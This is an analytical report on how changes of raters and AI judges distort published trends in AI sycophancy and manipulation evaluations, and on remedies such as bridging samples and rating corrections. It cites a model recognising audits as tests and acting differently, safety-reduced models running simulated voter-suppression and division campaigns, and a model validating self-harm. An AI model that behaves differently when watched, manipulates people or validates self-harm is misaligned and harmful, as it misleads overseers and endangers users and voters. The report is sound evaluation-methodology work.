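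A trend based on a score cutoff can be especially sensitive to a change of judge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, in a way that shaped its choices, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted those that scored at least 6. A judge that scored every transcript one point lower would remove all the 6s from the count. If there were many 6s, the rate could fall sharply even though the two judges barely disagreed.

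The result also raises a problem that no choice of raters can solve. If a newer model recognises tests more often and flatters less when it does, its measured sycophancy will fall while its flattery of real users stays the same. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

In Anthropic's manipulation tests, even the targets are AI models. The tests measure whether a version of each model with reduced safety training can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. The model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to deepen divisions between groups in the other. The table shows each model's median score out of 32 for how well it carried out the campaign.

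| Model | Discouraging voters | Deepening divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 continues the series and places that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. The scores show that newer models run the simulated campaigns more skilfully, but not that they would mislead more people, because Claude also plays the people they target. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's result inconclusive for this reason and because the model scored close to the maximum. The company is developing a more realistic evaluation. If it uses human participants, its results can't be added to the present series, and the choice between members of the public and professionals will matter a great deal.

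People still do some of the judging at Anthropic. The company hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Its description of these workers covers fair pay and safe working conditions but not their number, qualifications or countries, so the same description could still be accurate if Anthropic replaced them with specialists. The crowd workers contribute to both training and evaluation, but the card doesn't specify whether the same individuals do both.

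Anthropic's policy experts review conversations about mental health. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Each figure had a margin of error of 14 points. The experts saw improvements too, but they also noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope with difficult emotions. Anthropic changed the instructions in its Claude app to reduce this. The overall score did not reveal this harmful validation, but the experts' observations don't provide a number to compare across models.

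Human graders give numerical estimates in some of Anthropic's tests of dangerous biological knowledge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review on thezvi's blog, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. That increase shows progress only if the graders were equally demanding for both sets of reports. An expert who works quickly might estimate half as many days as a slower colleague for the same report.

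OpenAI gives an unusually direct warning in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in previous cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. When it updated some of its alignment evaluations less than three weeks after Astra's launch, it kept the original results and added Astra's scores on the new versions, so readers can see how much the scores changed when the tests did.

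Replacing lay raters with AI judges might have an effect similar to switching to experts. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two AI judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average endorsement scores (weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65), while the average lay scores agreed with them less well (0.41). The AI judges agreed more closely with each other (0.75). That could mean they share some blind spots, but the comparison with the trained raters used fewer replies, and disagreement between those raters would also have lowered the AI judges' agreement with them.

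There seems to be no documented case of a published sycophancy or manipulation trend changing direction because a developer replaced lay raters with experts. The closest known switch was from professionals on GDPval to AI judges on GDPval-AA, which measures the quality of office work. For now, the argument that a change of raters can distort these trends rests on arithmetic and on analogies with fields such as fiction, where lay and expert raters judged the same work.

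## How can results be kept comparable when the raters change?

The best way to keep a trend comparable is to have the old and new raters judge some of the same answers, called a bridging sample. Ideally, the sample includes answers from both the older and the newer model. Both groups judge it under the same protocol, during the same weeks, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Other remedies cost less but rely on assumptions that may not hold.

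### Two groups of raters and two models

Let L₁ and L₂ again be the lay raters' results for the older and newer models, and E₁ and E₂ the experts' results. With all four, an evaluator can make five comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L₂ − L₁ | How the model changed for lay raters |
| E₂ − E₁ | How the model changed for experts |
| E₁ − L₁ | The gap between the groups on the older model |
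| E₂ − L₂ | The gap between the groups on the newer model |
| (E₂ − L₂) − (E₁ − L₁) | Whether that gap changed |

If the gap changed, as it did in translation and fiction, no single correction will work for both models.

A company that only wants an expert trend only needs its experts, who already judge the newer model, to judge some of the older model's answers too. The company must have saved those answers or be able to run the older model again. Without L₂, however, it won't learn whether the newer model misleads ordinary people more often.

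Suppose each group of raters judges 400 answers and marks about 40% of them as sycophantic. If the groups judge different answers, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 7 percentage points. If they judge the same 400 answers and disagree on 20% of them, the margin falls to about 4 points. The margin on the change in this gap between two models is about 6 points, even when both groups judge the same answers. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many answers.

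Both groups also need the same instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts themselves and then rewrote the vague guide for one task. Agreement among the same three raters on that task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. A company that hired experts and improved its guide at the same time could easily attribute the whole change to the experts.

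The choice of replies that experts rate can reverse whether they seem stricter or more lenient than lay raters. Suppose lay raters flagged 30% of an older model's replies as sycophantic, and an evaluator gives experts 200 flagged replies and 200 unflagged ones. The experts flag 70% of those lay raters had flagged and 20% of the others, or 45% of the sample. Lay raters had flagged 50% of the sample, so the experts seem more lenient. But across all the model's replies, experts would flag 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%, more than the lay raters' 30%.

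*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the same problem in school testing, where new scorers can look stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on how the evaluator selected the old answers. Choosing those answers at random avoids the problem. Reweighting a non-random sample gives the right averages, but *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. It also helps if two of the original raters judged each old answer, because some of the apparent gap between lay raters and experts is ordinary disagreement that would also appear between two lay raters.

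School testing programmes routinely use bridging samples. NAEP, the US national school assessment, has its current scorers re-mark a pool of answers that earlier scorers marked. NCES, the agency that runs it, expects a kappa above 0.7 on questions with two or three possible points and investigates when agreement is too low. The clinically trained raters in Chi and colleagues' study reached only 0.40 on endorsement, though on a different scale. Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, found large errors when they linked two versions of a test through old written answers that nobody had rescored. Having one person rescore the answers worked about as well as having two.

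In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) used the overlap between two raters to estimate a trend that had been obscured when the second rater joined. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for a recruitment firm. One rater scored recordings from every batch between March and August 2026. A stricter rater joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, and the upward trend in average scores flattened. The new rater's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first rater's on the same batches. Because the new rater scored about half the recordings, this difference would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. After adjusting for it, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

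They could make this adjustment because the original reviewer stayed. If the stricter reviewer had replaced the original one, they couldn't have told whether lower scores came from the change of reviewer or from a worse agent. A company should therefore keep some of its lay raters until the experts have started work. The adjustment assumes that both reviewers received equally difficult recordings and that neither became stricter over time.

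### A lay panel alongside the experts

Experts' ratings don't show how often a chatbot misleads ordinary users, so a company whose users are mostly laypeople has a reason to keep a permanent lay panel alongside its experts. Chi and colleagues recommend a similar combination for emotional support, in which users judge whether a reply feels helpful, clinically informed ratings identify particular behaviours, and AI judges monitor large numbers of conversations.

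The company should publish the two groups' results separately. Suppose a model's wrong answers convince 70% of lay raters and 35% of experts. If the share of experts among the raters rose from 20% to 80%, the combined rate would fall from 63% to 42%. The company would seem to have cut the problem by a third just by hiring more experts.

The lay panel also has to stay comparable. Two groups of non-experts can give very different results, as they did in translation, so the company should keep recruiting from the same platform and countries with the same screening. Returning raters are useful for detecting problems because their earlier work provides overlap between rounds. For a manipulation test, it is probably better to recruit new people from the same population each time, since returning raters may become harder to mislead with practice, especially if someone has told them which answers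 were wrong.

The public may learn to distrust chatbots over the years. If a new panel accepts fewer of an older model's wrong answers than the original panel did, people have probably become more careful. The evaluator should then compare that model with a newer one using the new panel's ratings of both.

### Test answers with known flaws

Evaluators can also check raters against a fixed set of answers with known flaws. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* describes how test-scoring companies mix "validity responses", which experts have scored in advance, into the answers raters mark. NAEP uses answers from earlier years to decide whether new scorers are ready to start.

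An AI evaluator could give raters the wrong answer about lung reduction surgery and the reply that praises a hopeless business plan, along with sound answers to check whether they report flaws that aren't there. If raters catch 70 of 100 known flaws one year and 50 the next, their sensitivity has probably fallen. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so a fall from 70 to 60 could be due to chance.

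Raters may remember these answers or discuss them online. Developers may also train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) published its test questions with a request not to train models on them, but the request can't be enforced. Keeping some items secret and replacing a portion each year offers better protection. If raters catch far more of the old flaws than of new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably learned the old ones. A model that does well only on old questions may also have been trained on them.

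Secret items become outdated too. Flattery that a researcher writes for a test tends to be obvious, and a newer model may flatter more subtly. Raters could catch 90% of the planted cases every year while missing a growing share of the real ones.

### Correcting the measured rate

When raters act as detectors, an evaluator who knows their error rates can estimate how common a behaviour really is. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the measured rate gives:

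p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the error rates.

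That uncertainty can be very large. Suppose lay raters mark endorsement in 32.4% of replies and have a specificity of 86%. The table uses the sensitivity Chi and colleagues measured and both ends of its 95% interval.

| Sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 42% | 66% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 30% |

If experts later report 45% for a newer model, we can't tell whether endorsement has risen or fallen. If we estimated sensitivity from 300 confirmed endorsements instead of 30, the range for the true rate would be about 36% to 45%, ignoring other sources of error. But to find 300 endorsements at a true rate of 40%, experts would have to judge about 750 replies, and those ratings would already give the rate to within 3.5 points. The correction therefore saves work only if the evaluator can reuse the error rates for other replies or other models.

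Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate. An AI judge marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. This correction increased the error because the judge was much less able to tell right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

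The formula can also give impossible results. If the lay raters in the example marked only 10% of replies, the corrected rate would be −9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labels.

Fiedler found another method more dependable. For the present problem, it would start from expert ratings of a sample of each model's replies and use lay ratings of all the replies to improve the estimate:

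estimate = expert rate in sample + λ × (lay rate in all replies − lay rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely lay ratings track expert ones, and falls to zero when the two are unrelated. Suppose experts mark 38% of a sample, lay raters mark 30% of the same sample and 33% of all replies, and λ is 0.5. The sample seems to contain slightly less endorsement than the full set, so the method adds half of the 3-point difference between the lay figures to the experts' 38%, giving 39.5%. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

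Rating the same cases directly is usually better still. Crayton (2026) found this in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, which tested whether models invent facts about things that don't exist. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another insisted that the thing was real. When an AI rater judged 300 matched pairs of replies, the insistent prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 7 points (interval 2 to 12). Correcting a less reliable automatic scorer gave an increase of 3 points (interval −15 to 20). No people rated the replies, so even the better estimate may be wrong.

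None of these corrections can convert one group's results into the other's when the raters themselves are the targets, because the two groups' figures then don't estimate a single true rate.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Many evaluations use graded scores, and individual raters differ in how strictly they use the scale. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of each answer and the severity of each rater at the same time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people's and AI models' ratings of summaries. In words, the model is:

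log(chance of the next higher score / chance of the current score) = answer quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

Criterion difficulty accounts for differences between criteria. For example, high scores may be rarer for accuracy than for style. Step difficulty accounts for some steps on the scale, such as from 4 to 5, being harder to achieve than others. If raters only approve or reject answers, and we set both difficulties to zero, the chance of approval is 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − severity)).

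| | Lenient lay rater (severity 0) | Strict expert (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's answer (quality 0.5) | 62% | 38% |
| Newer model's answer (quality 1.5) | 82% | 62% |

If the lay rater judges only the older model's answers and the expert judges only the newer model's, each approves 62% and the improvement disappears from the results. If both raters judge enough of the same answers, the Rasch model can estimate that the expert is one unit stricter and recover the improvement. Without any overlap, it can't separate differences in the raters' strictness from differences in the quality of the models' answers.

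The method works poorly when severity depends on the kind of answer. A physician may be strict about drug doses and relaxed about flattery. Zhang and Esposito warn that severity differs between types of failure, so one adjustment per rater can still point developers to the wrong problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine AI models with human raters of hate speech. The models differed from people in severity, and also in how they used the scale and responded to the group a comment targeted.

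A basic Rasch model also assumes that all raters would rank the answers in the same order, apart from random variation. Adjusting for severity could not reconcile the general readers and trained writers in the fiction experiment, who disagreed about whether people or prompted models wrote better.

### Using one AI judge for every model

When the human raters change, an evaluator can use an AI judge to score all the old and new answers again at little cost, which gives a common basis for comparison. The judge's model version, instructions and settings have to stay the same. Using the same product name doesn't guarantee this because, as Zhang and Esposito point out, the vendor can change the model behind it, so a downloaded copy is safer.

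Some evidence suggests that AI judges can do this job. Chi and colleagues' two judges agreed fairly well with the experts on endorsement (0.63 and 0.65), though agreement could well be lower on ordinary replies, which differ less than the ones the researchers selected. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their guides to 13 AI models and 165 crowdworkers. Twelve of the models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less.

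However, AI judges may favour the strongest models. In *CulturalRiddles*, native speakers checked answers to riddles about their own cultures. Two AI judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that the speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Nguyen and colleagues call this leniency towards the strongest models. Gemini got about 79% of the riddles right, so accepting 9% of its wrong answers would raise its score by only about two points, but this would still exaggerate progress if the judges were less lenient towards older models.

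Each AI judge also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the official one. The judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so adding a second judge helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

Medical experts and AI judges can disagree much more. The table shows average scores out of 5 from the medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026), for 45 answers in each of three languages. Concordance measures how closely the two sets of scores match, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

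| Language | Medical experts | AI judge | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 0.11 |

The experts' averages differ by 0.84 points between languages and the judge's by only 0.08. Experts in one language may have been stricter than those in another, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, an evaluator who replaced the experts with this judge would lose almost all of the difference the experts reported.

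A frozen judge can also become less reliable as models change, especially if developers train the models on its scores. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge with fresh expert ratings for each new model. When they replace the judge, they can compare the old and new judges' scores on the same stored answers.

### What evaluators should disclose, and what it costs

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes its raters unusually well. They were 46 contractors who earned $35 an hour and had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. Three of them graded each comparison. A separate team handled recruitment and could exclude people only for reasons such as failed attention checks. It excluded one person, and including that person's ratings would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

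An evaluation that reports sycophancy or manipulation should disclose at least:

- whether the raters were targets or detectors
- how many there were, how the evaluator recruited them, and what qualified them to judge the subject
- their instructions, scale, time limit, tools and pay
- how many people judged each answer, and the rule for combining their verdicts
- how far they agreed on each behaviour, and whom the evaluator excluded
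- whether their ratings also helped to train the model
- the exact version and instructions of any AI judge
- what has changed since the last published result, with the bridging results if the raters changed

Fiedler also asks evaluators who report corrected figures to include the error rates, their uncertainty, and whether the rates come from the same model. Crayton recommends publishing the number of errors of each type for each condition, since a good overall score can hide large differences between conditions.

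A full bridging sample with 400 answers from each of two models requires 800 judgements from each group of raters. At $3 each, the most Wen and colleagues paid for a verdict, the lay judgements would cost $2,400. Experts who earned $100 an hour and took five minutes per answer would cost about $6,700. Expert judgements of tasks as long as GDPval's would cost $68,800, at OpenAI's estimate of $86 each. Three raters per answer would triple these costs. Experts may also be too busy to take part. The HealMed team had trouble recruiting clinicians because of their workloads.

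Keeping results comparable can also conflict with confidentiality. The most realistic bridging samples contain users' private conversations, which a company may have promised to delete. Testing a model before release also means showing its answers to more outsiders, some of whom may work for competitors. A detailed list of specialists could reveal which industries the company plans to enter. But a company can publish its raters' qualifications, how closely they agree and the bridging results without releasing any conversations. Publishing the secret test items would make them useless, but the company could let an independent auditor inspect them.
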